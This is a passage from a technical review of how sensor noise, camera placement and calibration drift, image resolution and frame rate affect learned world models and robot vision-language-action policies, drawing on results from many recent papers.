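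The failure follows from the training objective, which an encoder can satisfy by copying the fixed noise into the code and ignoring the dot. The code then stays the same throughout a video, which makes it trivial to predict, and differs between videos, which meets the requirement that it vary.

Real sensors produce both noise that changes in every frame, such as shot noise, and noise that can stay the same for a whole recording, such as dust on a lens or a defective pixel. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), who list lens dust as a concern in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, added artificial noise with different persistence times to synthetic dot videos and to real video of a swinging pendulum. They used contrastive training, which pulls a predicted code towards the code of the true next frame and away from other codes, called negatives. If the negatives come from other recordings, the model can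 use a fixed noise pattern alone to distinguish them from the true next frame. With strong fixed noise, the probe's error on the pendulum's angle approached that of guessing.

Drawing the negatives from the same recording removed this failure, because every frame then shared the pattern. The method needs each recording to cover a representative range of the system's motion. It worked worst when the noise lasted about as long as the recording, so slow changes in a sensor could remain a problem.

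Noise that varies independently from frame to frame can also bias learned features, because in a finite dataset it has small chance correlations between successive frames. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) estimates their size as σ² × √(d/T), for noise variance σ², d measured values per frame and T samples. With 1,000 values and 100,000 samples, that is a tenth of the noise variance. If the real signal's correlations are weaker than these, the encoder can encode noise instead, and statistics computed on the training data do not reveal the problem.

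### When the camera itself fills the code

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) extends the result for fixed noise to anything that is constant within an episode but differs between episodes. The paper calls this the background, and names the scene, camera and lighting as parts of it. It proves that an encoder that represents only the background can achieve zero prediction error and still match any required distribution of codes. The usual safeguards depend only on that distribution, so they cannot rule this solution out. The proof assumes a continuous range of backgrounds, which a large and varied dataset approximates.

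A single fixed camera is harmless here, because a property that never varies cannot make the codes vary. The risk arises when data come from many cameras. Varied focal lengths helped depth models learn to infer the lens, but in a JEPA, differences between cameras can take up capacity in the codes needed to represent the cup and the arm.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues tested this on DROID, a collection of real robot videos whose scenes, lighting and objects change between episodes. When they trained without a further safeguard, only about 1 per cent of the code's variance was within episodes. They then scored the planned paths against the operators' recorded ones, with 100 per cent for matching the operator's path and 0 for not moving. In these runs, the average score peaked at 8 per cent during training and later fell far below zero. The cameras and their noise were real, but so many things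 changed between episodes that we cannot tell from this experiment how much the cameras contributed.

The remedy was an inverse-dynamics term, which requires a small network to predict the action from two successive codes. If the codes never change within an episode, the network can't do this unless the action can be inferred from the episode alone, so codes that omit the arm raise the loss. With the term, the path score rose to 31 per cent.

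The inverse-dynamics term does not remove the camera's influence from the code. Even with the term, only 12 per cent of the variance lay within episodes, so most of the code's variation still distinguished one episode from another. The term also preserves only information that helps identify the action. In a version of the Sobal experiment with three dots, inverse dynamics recovered the dot that the actions controlled, with an error of 0.035. It did not recover the stationary dot, for which the error of 0.272 was no better than chance. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* raises a similar concern about objects that a robot handles. A cup is still most of the time and moves only on contact, so the action explains little of its variation, and a small code may represent the arm but not the cup.

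*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), which studies WAMs, describes how a latent code can keep a moving arm's colour and rough outline but lose its pose, because the pose changes faster.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) shows that the JEPA objective selects sets of features that predict one another, so the common description of JEPA as favouring slow features is too simple. The theory explains why, in an experiment by the Enigma Team, a small pattern took over most of the code when it was fixed but not when it changed at every observation. It also implies that an unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict others, which the paper confirms in synthetic image sequences. By the same reasoning, a code might retain a camera's exposure setting, because the setting affects the brightness of the whole next image.

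### Reconstruction under distractors

Reconstruction has the opposite weakness, because it rewards encoding whatever reduces pixel error, whether or not it is predictable. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3, a widely used reconstruction-based world model, on a synthetic shape that jumped to a random position at every step over random video backgrounds. The model's learned code recorded the position almost perfectly, although the position was useless for prediction. Over 15 steps of prediction without new images, the model lost track of which shape it was, even though the shape's identity followed from the actions.

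Removing reconstruction did not always solve this problem. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder, already encoded the shape's properties poorly under random backgrounds. It had the best results on most simulated control tasks when the background video played in order, but not when the frames were random.

In *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026), DreamerV3's mean return over six simulated control tasks fell from 777 to 397 when a new background image appeared at every step. Islam and Huber's model reconstructs only the image regions that a learned mask selects, and an inverse-dynamics term helps train the mask. Its mean return was higher than DreamerV3's with the changing backgrounds, at 490, but about 9 per cent lower without them, at 708.

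Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, question how much of the failure comes from reconstruction. They simulated a four-number signal mixed with a four-number disturbance and gave each model a code of four numbers. As the disturbance grew, the reconstruction-based models lost the signal, while JEPA largely kept it. But a standard linear compression method still captured the signal in its fifth to eighth components, because the disturbance occupied the first four. An autoencoder with a larger code, which then selected the four most predictable numbers, matched or outperformed JEPA. At least in this linear system, much of the failure came from the small code.

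In all of these image experiments except DROID, the researchers added the disturbances themselves. Shot noise probably affects a reconstruction-based model less than the results suggest. It is nearly independent from pixel to pixel, so each number in the code could describe the noise of only about one pixel, while a number that gives the cup's position improves the prediction of hundreds. A background video is easier to compress because its pixels change together. Among real sensor effects, flickering light and jumps in exposure resemble a background video more closely than shot noise does.

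## How camera placement and calibration drift enter a model

A model can average away some noise because it varies from frame to frame, but a camera's position usually stays the same for a whole recording and affects every pixel. The camera views the scene from one side, while the arm moves along axes fixed to its own base. To turn what the camera sees into movement, a robot needs the relation between the two, called the hand-eye calibration. Either someone measures this relation and gives it to the model, or the model learns it in its weights during training.

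### A world model that misjudges direction

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) tested a world model that had to infer the relation. The model, V-JEPA 2-AC, combines an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video with a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID. The predictor takes the encoder's code for the current image, the gripper's pose and a proposed movement, and predicts the next image's code. The robot is given a picture of the goal, searches for the movement whose predicted code is closest to the goal's code, makes that movement and plans again from the new image.

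A movement is a set of distances along the robot's own x, y and z axes. To predict what "5 centimetres along x" will look like, the model needs the direction of x in the image. It receives no camera position, so it has to infer the directions of the axes from the image. The robot's base would show them, but it is often out of frame, and the problem then has no well-defined answer.

The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, then used it for every experiment. The robot picked up a cup and put it in place in 80 per cent of trials, but that figure applies to a camera position chosen to suit the model.

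To measure the sensitivity, they moved the camera along a circle around the centre of the table. On this circle, 0 degrees is at the robot's base and 90 degrees is to its left. They covered roughly 35 to 85 degrees, because the model had trained only on DROID's left-hand cameras. At each position the robot made 200 random movements in the horizontal plane, and the model inferred each movement from the images before and after it. The researchers then looked for the 2 × 2 matrix W that best converts the inferred movements A into the actual movements B:

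W* = the W that minimises ‖AW − B‖

Apart from a scale factor, W* was close to a rotation at every camera position, and the angle of that rotation grew almost linearly with the camera's angle. If the model had the right axes, W* would be the identity matrix.

Assran and colleagues do not explain the straight line, but it would appear if the model always used the average camera angle in its training data, μ. With the camera at angle α, the inferred axes would be off by α − μ, which is linear in α. If the model also extracts some information about the true angle, the formula that Noor and Arifin used for focal length gives an average estimate of μ + ρ(α − μ). The error is then (1 − ρ)(α − μ) in size, which is still a straight line but less steep.

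Replanning hides much of this error. If the robot travels the full remaining distance d in a direction that is off by θ, it ends up 2d × sin(θ/2) from the goal. With 20 centimetres to go and an error of 20 degrees, it is 6.9 centimetres away after the first movement and 2.4 after the second. The real robot behaved similarly. It always came within 4 centimetres of the goal, and each step brought it closer, but by less than a correct step would have. Grasping tolerates less error, because a gripper that is slightly off misses the rim of the cup.

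Since the error is mostly a rotation, a single matrix could correct it. The robot would make some random movements, compare them with the model's inferences, and then rotate every planned movement before carrying it out. Assran and colleagues propose this procedure but did not use it in their experiments. The rotation would not correct errors in the length of a movement. In one reaching example, the model's top-rated movement was about 5 centimetres, but the right one was 10. Someone would also have to repeat the procedure whenever the camera moved.

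Adding DROID's right-hand camera views to the training data made performance worse when the model's input didn't identify the camera. The same thing happened in the example with two focal lengths, where a model without information about the lens had to fit a single compromise between two incompatible rules.

### When the supplied calibration is wrong

Other models receive the camera's calibration as an input. Researchers can test these by falsifying the numbers while the camera stays where it is.

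*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second visual pathway to the vision-language-action model π0.5. An encoder combines images from several cameras with each camera's recorded position, orientation and lens parameters, and passes a compact summary to the policy, which also keeps its ordinary images. In 16 simulated two-armed tasks, Han and colleagues added a random error to each camera's recorded position and orientation and kept it fixed for the whole episode. Errors with standard deviations of 20 millimetres and 2 degrees along each axis lowered success from 52.56 to 52.13 per cent, and errors of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees lowered it to 50.38 per cent. If each condition had the benchmark's usual 1,600 trials, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points, so chance could account for much of even the larger loss.

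The policy uses the second pathway, since π0.5 without it scored only 35.88 per cent with the same number of cameras. But the benefit may come mostly from the extra image processing, which would work even if the camera positions were only roughly correct.

*AxisGuide* (Jang, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to show the policy which way the robot's axes point. It draws an arrow for each of the three axes at the gripper's position in the image and supplies the arrows as extra image channels. In a simulated task with a bowl in unfamiliar places, the arrows raised success from 52.38 to 65.71 per cent. When the recorded camera position was off by 3 centimetres, success was 62.4 per cent, and adding rotation errors of 3 and 6 degrees gave 61.4 and 63.3 per cent. With around 200 trials per condition, these differences could be due to chance. Slightly misplaced arrows still show roughly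 which way each axis runs.

*GeoProp* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tolerates less rotation. It calculates where the gripper should appear in the image and reads the visual features at that spot. It outperformed policies without this step as long as calibration errors stayed within 2.5 centimetres or 1.5 degrees. The features lie on a 14 by 14 grid of cells, each 16 pixels wide. With a 45-degree field of view, turning the camera sideways by 1.5 degrees would shift the calculated spot by about 7 pixels, or nearly half a cell. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction barely moves points near the centre of the image, and roll errors did much less harm than pitch or yaw errors.

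Calibration errors reduce success more when the calibration is used to produce the policy's main image. *HOMEWARD* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents software that converts the view from a moved camera back into the training view before the policy sees it. The software draws the moving arm from the measured joint angles and the recorded position of the training camera. When that record was wrong by 20 millimetres and 2 degrees, success on a set of long simulated tasks fell from 71.1 to 58.9 per cent for the policy OpenVLA-OFT, and from 92.4 to 86.6 per cent for π0.5. Errors of about the same size had reduced VersaCamVLA's success by less than half a point, probably because they distort only a supplement to the main image, whereas in HOMEWARD the errors put the arm in the wrong place in the main image.

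### When the camera itself moves

Most VLAs receive no calibration at all. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, describe what the weights must then contain. The policy sees an object's displacement from the camera's point of view, Δp_camera, but must output a movement in the robot's own axes:

Δp_robot = R × Δp_camera

Here R is the rotation between the two sets of axes. Because R is not an input, a policy trained with one camera learns that camera's R along with everything else.

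Li and colleagues trained two VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.7, on a real arm filmed from five positions. They then moved three of the cameras around the robot's base and ran 300 trials at each offset. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Not moved | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |

Rotating a camera 5 degrees around the base from one metre away moves it about 9 centimetres. Policies trained from a single viewpoint can be even more fragile. In simulation, a 15-degree rotation reduced π0's success rate from 65.3 to 6.3 per cent.

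Performance fell by similar amounts in other experiments. Lyu and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on the 1,599 simulated camera changes in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark. The model succeeded in 62.5 per cent of cases overall, but in only 22.0 per cent at the most severe level. When Han and colleagues moved the cameras of a real two-armed robot, the average success rate of π0.5 fell from 41.67 to 13.33 per cent, and its success rate at stacking three cubes fell from 55 to 5 per cent.

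The errors can also affect a movement's length more than its direction, unlike V-JEPA 2-AC's rotated axes. In the simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the first planned movement pointed within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction, but its length was wrong by 17 to 28 per cent. An engineer who checked only the arm's initial direction would have missed the problem. These policies also received the joint angles and the view from a wrist camera that had not moved, which may have helped them keep the right direction.

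### Why the two sets of results agree

It may seem odd that a 5-degree error in the record costs about 2 points while a 5-degree movement of the camera costs 10 or more. The policies and tasks differ, but so does what the policy sees. Write the policy's action as

action = π(h(s, φ), φ̂)

where h(s, φ) is the image, φ is the camera's true calibration and φ̂ is the calibration that the policy uses, whether someone supplied it or training built it in. Falsifying the record changes φ̂ and leaves φ alone. Moving the camera of an ordinary VLA changes φ and leaves φ̂ alone. The mismatch between the two can be equally large in both cases, but only moving the camera changes the image.

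Li and colleagues provide evidence that unfamiliar images reduce a model's success even when the calibration is correct. Their method, CamVLA, plans movements in the camera's axes and converts them with an estimate of R. In one test they replaced the estimate with the exact value. Success from new viewpoints still fell from 52.3 to 26.3 per cent when the training viewpoints were 45 degrees apart instead of 15.

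Lyu and colleagues did the reverse, using the simulator's exact depth and camera positions to redraw each image from the training viewpoint before giving it to the policy. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 79.7 to 90.4 per cent on one set of tasks and from 35.3 to 76.1 per cent on a set of long tasks.

The tests cover four combinations of camera and record:

| Camera | Calibration in use | Example | Success |
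|---|---|---|---|
| In its training position | Wrong by 20 mm and 2° | VersaCamVLA (Han and colleagues) | 52.56% → 52.13% |
| Moved | Correct for the new position | VersaCamVLA (Han and colleagues) | 53.44% → 52.63% |
| Moved | None supplied | π0.5 (Han and colleagues) | 48.88% → 32.88% |
| Still moving | Out of date | π0.5 with HOMEWARD (Lyu and colleagues) | 66.1%, against 82.5% with updates |

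The second row shows that a policy can handle a moved camera if it is given the new position and its encoder has trained on many viewpoints. VersaCamVLA's encoder had trained on many viewpoints, partly because the wrist cameras moved with the arms during the demonstrations.

An ordinary accident, in which someone knocks the camera and nobody updates the record, belongs with the last row. The falsified-record tests do not cover this case, because their images still came from the usual camera position. VersaCamVLA's loss of less than half a point in those tests therefore does not show that it would still perform well if a knock shifted the camera by 20 millimetres and 2 degrees and the record stayed the same.

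A model that estimates the camera's calibration needs no record of it, but the estimate can be wrong. When Li and colleagues moved the real cameras by 15 degrees, the average error in CamVLA's estimate of camera orientation rose from 2.49 to 9.39 degrees. CamVLA with π0 still did better than π0 alone, at 29.3 against 16.0 per cent. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, correcting with a poor estimate was sometimes worse than not correcting at all. In 53 simulated cases, the camera had moved straight back from the scene and HOMEWARD's estimate of its position was wrong by more than 20 centimetres. π0.5 succeeded in all 53 cases without the correction and in 67.9 per cent of them with it.

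### Calibration errors in the training data

A policy that takes calibration as an input also learns from the calibration recorded with its training data. Jang and colleagues cite DROID as evidence that large datasets with calibrated cameras exist, but some of DROID's recorded extrinsics are faulty. These faults could affect any model that uses the extrinsics. V-JEPA 2-AC did not use them, so the faults cannot explain its rotation error.

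The effect of a calibration error depends on whether the error varies. Suppose every training record lists a camera's tilt as 30 degrees when it is really 32. The model learns how images look when the recorded tilt is 30, and it works well as long as the error stays the same. If a technician later measures the tilt and enters 32, the recorded tilt changes by 2 degrees even though the camera hasn't moved. The model then performs worse unless someone retrains it on corrected data.

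If the errors in the recorded camera angle vary between episodes, they act like the measurement noise that makes motion look damped. Suppose the true angle varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the records contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A linear model with no other information about the angle then learns to multiply changes in the recorded angle by 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the camera moves by 10 degrees and the new record is exact, the model corrects for only 8 degrees. This result is calculated from the regression formula, not measured, and a model that can also infer the angle from the image might do better.

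Calibration can also supply training labels. CamVLA learns to estimate the camera's pose using measured poses as labels, so it would reproduce any error that all the measurements share. Errors in the camera's position would do little harm, because CamVLA plans relative movements. A point at p_camera has the robot coordinates R × p_camera + τ, where R is the camera's rotation and τ is its position. Subtracting one point from another cancels an error in τ but not an error in R. At the 15-degree offset, CamVLA's estimate of τ was wrong by 27 centimetres, which had no effect on the movements.

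The same subtraction also reduces the effect of joint encoder errors. The 0.1-degree shoulder error shifts the calculated gripper position by 1.4 millimetres, but it changes a 10-centimetre movement by less than 0.2 millimetres. Training data recorded as relative movements are therefore less exposed to encoder errors than data recorded as absolute positions. Methods that mark the gripper in the image still need its absolute position, and Jang and colleagues note that errors in the robot's kinematics shift their arrows as camera errors do.

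### Offsets, knocks and slow drift

A calibration error can be there from the start, appear suddenly or grow over time. If the true value is φ₀, the three cases are

- a fixed offset: φ₀ + b throughout;
- a knock at time t₀: φ₀ before it and φ₀ + b afterwards;
- drift at rate r: φ₀ + rt.

If a camera's offset is the same during data collection and use, the model learns to compensate for it, so the offset causes trouble only when someone removes it. A knock to the camera makes the policy suddenly worse, which an operator may notice. Slow drift is harder to notice because performance barely changes from one day to the next.

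Most of the experiments above simulate an offset or a camera that has already been knocked out of place. Han and colleagues held each error fixed within an episode, and the cameras in Li and colleagues' main experiment stayed still after being moved. Li and colleagues also added random rotation errors to CamVLA's calibration, and success fell only from 64.0 to 58.7 per cent at 5 degrees. But they drew a new error at each planning step, so errors in opposite directions could partly cancel. A constant 5-degree error skews every movement the same way, and this test does not measure how much that would reduce success.

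Lyu and colleagues simulated a camera that moved from its training position to a new one over the first 120 control steps (6 seconds) of the task. Their software estimated the camera's position either once, at the start, or each time the policy planned. With a single estimate, π0.5 succeeded in 66.1 per cent of episodes, slightly less than the 67.5 per cent without correction. With repeated estimates, it succeeded in 82.5 per cent.

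Repeated estimation is a disadvantage when the camera is still, because every estimate contains some error. On the long tasks with a displaced but stationary camera, π0.5 with an earlier version of the software had a success rate of 92.6 per cent with one estimate and 83.1 per cent with repeated ones. As with the Kalman filter, the best setting depends on how fast the camera is likely to move.

A single check at the start can also miss drift. HOMEWARD can switch its correction off when the camera seems not to have moved. In the mildest drift condition, the camera had covered only 8 per cent of its path when the software first checked. Lyu and colleagues calculated that a single check would have switched the correction off in about 95 per cent of these episodes. The success rate for π0.5 would have been 84.8 per cent instead of 90.0.

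Even the mildest of these simulated drifts covers 10 degrees in 6 seconds, far faster than a mount that sags over weeks. Within a single task, a sagging mount is practically a fixed offset, so the tests with fixed errors are more relevant to it than the tests with a moving camera. Detecting such slow drift depends on which earlier image the current one is compared with. If a mount turns by 0.1 degrees a week and the alarm threshold is 0.5 degrees, a weekly comparison with the previous week's image never raises the alarm, while a comparison with the original training image raises it after about five weeks.

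Drift during data collection could also create a shortcut. If operators record all the cup demonstrations in March and all the drawer demonstrations in June, a slight change in the camera's angle between those months helps identify the task. The experiment by Xing and colleagues showed that a policy can use viewpoint in this way, but they varied the viewpoints deliberately. It is unknown whether a drift of a degree or less would be enough.

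None of these studies measured how a working robot's hand-eye calibration changed over weeks or months. Zhao and colleagues mention mild calibration drift in their real-robot tests, but they measured only the effects of synthetic errors. The evidence therefore shows how much performance a policy loses for an error of a given size, but not how soon a real robot would develop an error that large.

For touch, force and inertial sensors, the effects of drift on learned models have to be inferred from how the sensors work. A force sensor's zero point can shift as it warms up. If a policy has learned to treat a reading above 2 newtons as contact, an upward shift of more than 2 newtons will make it detect contact when the gripper is touching nothing. Resetting the sensor to zero before each attempt removes the shift, provided the gripper is touching nothing then. Resetting does not correct a change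 in sensitivity, which a worn touch pad might cause. If the pad's response to a given force falls by 20 per cent, a policy that tightens its grip until the reading reaches a learned value will squeeze 25 per cent harder.

The inertial sensor error that grows to 6 degrees in ten minutes reaches only 0.06 degrees in a 6-second demonstration. The training data for a policy that learns from such short demonstrations would therefore contain almost no orientation error, but the error could become a hundred times as large when the policy runs for ten minutes without a reset.

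## What limited resolution and frame rate leave out

Unlike noise and calibration errors, limited resolution can lose information even when every reading is correct, because different scenes can produce the same reading. Suppose each pixel covers 2.9 millimetres of the scene and the cup stands close to the tray's wall. A black gap 1 millimetre wide between them darkens a pixel by 35 per cent. A half-dark shadow 2 millimetres wide, where the cup touches the wall, darkens it by the same amount. In the earlier notation, h(s₁, φ) = h(s₂, φ). Knowing the focal length would help tell whether a cup looks large because it is near or because the lens is longer, but knowing φ doesn't help tell the gap from the shadow.

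Suppose a cup touched the wall in 70 per cent of the training images with a given camera reading. If nothing else in a new image with that reading distinguishes the two cases, the best estimate is a 70 per cent chance of contact. More images from the same camera make that percentage more precise, but they can't show whether the cup touches the wall in this particular image. Rounding brightness to 256 levels also gives different states the same reading.

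### What one pixel and one frame cover

At distance Z, a pixel covers a width of Z divided by the focal length in pixels. For the cup at 0.6 metres and a focal length of 600 pixels, that is 1 millimetre. Many policies shrink their images first. Reducing a 640-pixel-wide image to 224 pixels increases the width each pixel covers to about 2.9 millimetres and shrinks the cup's image from 100 pixels to 35. A model can still locate a long, sharp edge to a fraction of a pixel, because the pixels along the edge change brightness as it moves. The width each pixel covers matters more for details with two edges inside one pixel, such as the gap.

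For a stereo camera with focal length f, lens spacing B and a shift of d pixels between its two images, the distance is Z = f × B / d. A small error δ in d changes the distance by about

Z² × δ / (f × B)

With lenses 5 centimetres apart, a quarter-pixel matching error produces a depth error of 3 millimetres at 0.6 metres and 12 millimetres at 1.2 metres. If the software matched images already shrunk to 224 pixels, the focal length would fall to 210 pixels, and the same matching error would produce a depth error of 8.6 millimetres at 0.6 metres.

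*RoGSW4RLD* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from robot video, includes a related test on 16 clips. Shrinking the images eightfold in each direction and enlarging them again raised the average relative depth error from 0.160 to 0.227. For surfaces 1.5 to 5 metres away, it rose from 0.191 to 0.482. Some of that increase may occur because blurred images differ from those the model was trained on.

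A camera can miss events shorter than the gap between its frames. At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, so a camera with a very short exposure would record 60 per cent of contacts lasting 20 milliseconds. The world model in *RoboJEPA* (2026) takes a step every 200 milliseconds, and frames that far apart would record 10 per cent of these contacts. If a contact moved an object, a later frame may still show the result.

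### Blur and aliasing

Blur fades fine detail by averaging neighbouring values, while aliasing turns it into a coarser pattern that is not in the original signal. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (Nhu, Son and Lin, 2025) states the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, by which the sampling rate must exceed twice the signal's highest frequency to avoid aliasing. Otherwise, components above half the sampling rate appear as slower ones.

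Suppose the tray has fine ridges 3 millimetres apart. If software shrinks the image by keeping single pixels about 2.9 millimetres apart, the ridges appear as broad bands 60 millimetres apart. Averaging each block of pixels first also loses the ridges, but the false bands then have only about 5 per cent of the ridges' contrast, which is too faint to be convincing.

Aliasing also happens in time. If the gripper vibrates 28 times per second, a camera running at 30 frames per second records a slow sway of 2 cycles per second. A world model trained on those frames could learn the sway as part of the arm's dynamics. Motion blur from a 10-millisecond exposure would not prevent this, because it would reduce the vibration's recorded amplitude by only 12 per cent. Dropping frames makes aliasing more likely. *RoboJEPA* reduces faster recordings to its own frame rate by keeping every nth frame, so any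 motion above 2.5 cycles per second would alias.

### When more pixels help

Developers can test whether the lost detail matters by changing the input size and retraining. *Where to Look and at What Precision* (Qian, Jia and Zhang, 2026) does this with ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations, on the simulated benchmarks LIBERO and RLBench10. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports the same kind of test for a vision-language-action model on CALVIN, which scores the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. On RoboCasa, *HIVE-Bench* (2026) enlarged stored images, which adds pixels but no captured detail.

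| Benchmark | Image width in pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 64, 128, 256 | 80.2%, 79.0%, 70.5% |
| RLBench10 | 64, 128, 256 | 36.8%, 42.2%, 50.3% |
| CALVIN | 224, 512, 768 | 3.86, 3.83, 3.84 tasks |
| RoboCasa | 224, enlarged to 320 | 31.2%, 32.4% |

Only RLBench10 shows a clear gain from higher resolution. Its policies had a single front camera, while the LIBERO policies also had a wrist camera, in which each pixel covers a smaller area as the gripper approaches an object. That may be why the LIBERO policies needed less resolution, though the tasks also differ. The 256-pixel policy on LIBERO used a different image network, so resolution alone may not explain its drop. CALVIN's standard images are only 200 pixels wide, so the larger inputs may have contained no new detail.

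Detail seems to help most in the parts of the image that matter for the planned action. Qian and colleagues kept the 64-pixel policy and added 32 small patches from the original 512-pixel images. A learned selector chose the patches based on the planned action. The success rate rose to 84.2 per cent on LIBERO and 65.3 per cent on RLBench10, higher than any full-image policy they tested. The extra network and training may account for part of the improvement.

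A model can also depend on a particular resolution that the task doesn't require. In *RynnVLA-001* (2025), performance dropped substantially when the image width fell from 384 to 256 pixels. The paper attributes the drop to the component that compresses the images, which had trained only on 512-pixel images. If so, the drop came from a sensor assumption made in pretraining rather than from the loss of detail.

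Higher resolution has helped more consistently when general-purpose vision-language models judge or choose actions. *EVE* (2025) uses such models to check a robot policy's actions, and rendering their images at 256 and 512 pixels improved results, especially in contact-heavy tasks. *Embo-Harness* (2026), which uses frontier models directly as robot policies, also reports substantial gains from higher resolution. But a model may not receive all the detail in a high-resolution file. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that part of an image can fail to reach the model even when the user sends the whole image, and that some models then give confident but wrong answers.

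### The frame interval as an assumption

If the cup moves 1 centimetre between two images, its speed is 0.5 metres per second when the images are 20 milliseconds apart, but 0.05 metres per second when they are 200 milliseconds apart. Many policies receive images in order but without their capture times, so the frame interval becomes a sensor parameter that training builds in, like the focal length in the earlier example.

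Wang, Clark and Song (2026), in *Chronos Policy*, tested this on a simulated conveyor belt. A standard policy trained at 20 images per second succeeded in 73.1 per cent of trials. When the rate varied between 12.5 and 33.3 images per second, with delays of up to 50 milliseconds, its success rate fell to 15.6 per cent. The success rate of their own policy, which receives the time of each observation and planned action, fell from 82.0 to 77.6 per cent.

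Training on varied timing without timestamps gave mixed results, because the policy had to learn one compromise for many intervals. On the conveyor, this training raised the standard policy's success to 60.9 per cent under varied timing but lowered it to 53.6 per cent under normal timing. In a task that combined images with force readings, it lowered success under normal timing from 61.6 to 29.8 per cent.

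World models usually have the same limitation. *Unlocking Temporal Generalization in Hamiltonian Video Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that most of them learn a transition at a single frame rate. The springy wrist from the section on noise keeps 95 per cent of its displacement per step, but at half the frame rate the correct figure would be about 90 per cent. Nhu and colleagues therefore give their model the step length as an input and train it on many different step lengths.

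Converting all recordings to a common frame rate is simpler, but it works only for recordings that are fast enough. *RoboJEPA* combines data recorded at 1 to 60 frames per second and aims for a step of 200 milliseconds for all of it. Its conversion can drop frames but not create them, so by its formula a step in the slowest recordings would span one second.

Adding frames has diminishing returns. In *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), robots succeeded 11.65, 17.97 and 18.10 per cent of the time when 3, 8 and 10 frames were sampled from each pretraining video. For reward models, *ARS* (2026) reports that giving Robometer more than the 8 frames it had trained on did not improve results on long tasks. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows example progress scores that stay consistent whether the sampled frames are 10 or 100 apart. This consistency is useful for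 measuring slow progress, but it doesn't show whether the score would register a brief contact.

### The velocity blind spot

A sharp image of a pendulum at its lowest point looks the same whether the pendulum is swinging left or right. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, show what follows for world models of the JEPA type, whose training target is the code of a single next frame. Let q be the positions of everything in the scene, g the process that turns positions into an image, and E the encoder. The code is then

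z = E(g(q))

Velocity does not appear in this expression, so no encoder can put it into z, however large the network or the dataset, unless position alone determines velocity. A predictor that receives only z and the action learns the average outcome over the velocities that occurred with that image in training. In planning, if the goal is a single image, its code is the same whether the robot stops at the goal or passes through it at speed.

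The researchers tested four released versions of LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model, with linear probes. The probes explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in position but none of the variance in velocity. They also failed to recover velocity when given the codes of three successive frames. The proof does not predict this second failure, because the difference between two positions does indicate velocity. In some of the smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, probes did recover velocity from several successive codes.

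A further test ran a simulated system twice from the same position with opposite velocities, then divided the distance between the model's two predictions by the distance between the two real motions. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match. Models that received one frame scored exactly zero because both runs gave them identical inputs. Giving the predictor three frames raised the ratio to 0.89 for a freely moving ball and 1.12 for a pendulum, but only to 0.21 for a pole balanced on a cart.

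Zhang, Liu and colleagues' remedy, TI-JEPA, calculates a motion code from the differences between successive position codes and trains the model to predict both codes. It scored 0.66, 1.07 and 1.15 on the three systems. When the robot had to stop at a goal, TI-JEPA finished 23 to 64 per cent closer to it than a model given one frame. Compared with a model given three frames, it finished closer on the cart but slightly further away on the other two systems. Most of the benefit on the simpler systems therefore seems to come from using more than one frame. On a realistic block-pushing task, none of the models moved the block far enough to allow a comparison.

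The proof assumes that images have no motion blur, but real cameras produce it. With a 10-millisecond exposure, a cup moving at 0.3 metres per second leaves a smear 3 millimetres long. The smear covers 3 pixels in the full image but only about one after the image is shrunk to 224 pixels. Its length indicates the cup's speed, but not which of the two directions along the smear the cup moved.

### What a longer history or a second sensor can restore

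A longer history of frames adds information when the camera or an object moves. An object's positions in successive frames give its velocity, and moving a wrist camera from 0.6 to 0.2 metres away reduces the width each pixel covers from 2.9 millimetres to about 1. If the camera is fixed and the cup is still, extra frames only average out noise. A contact that happens between frames and moves nothing does not appear in any frame, so only a faster or different sensor can record it.

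Even when earlier frames contain the missing information, a policy may not learn to use it. In *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) trained eight policies on 80 simulated conveyor tasks, with and without two frames from the previous 0.2 seconds. Adding these frames raised success rates by 10 to 40 percentage points for three policies, but by at most one point for the other five. The three had all been pretrained on several frames at a time, although they differed from the rest in other ways too.

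A small network could estimate the belt's speed from two frames with an average error of 0.01 metres per second, so the frames did contain the speed information. Six of the policies tended to act as if the belt always ran at its average training speed. In a sample of their attempts with the earlier frames, 48 per cent of those at the slowest speed failed because the robot acted before the object arrived, and 69 per cent of those at the fastest failed because it acted too late. On a real conveyor, π0.5 with earlier frames scored 31 out of 100. Adding the network's speed estimate raised the score to 66, and adding the true speed raised it to 80. More data alone might not have closed this gap, since the training data already covered the full range of speeds.

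Tasks also differ in which information they need. In *SOAR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the input to trained world models. Halving the number of image positions reduced successes to 73 per cent of the original number in a block-pushing task but raised them to 108 per cent in an arm-reaching task. Removing the previous frame reduced successes to 95 per cent in pushing but to only 18 per cent in reaching, probably because the model needed two frames to infer the arm's velocity. The researchers changed the input rather than the camera, and did so only after training, so a model trained on the reduced input might do better.

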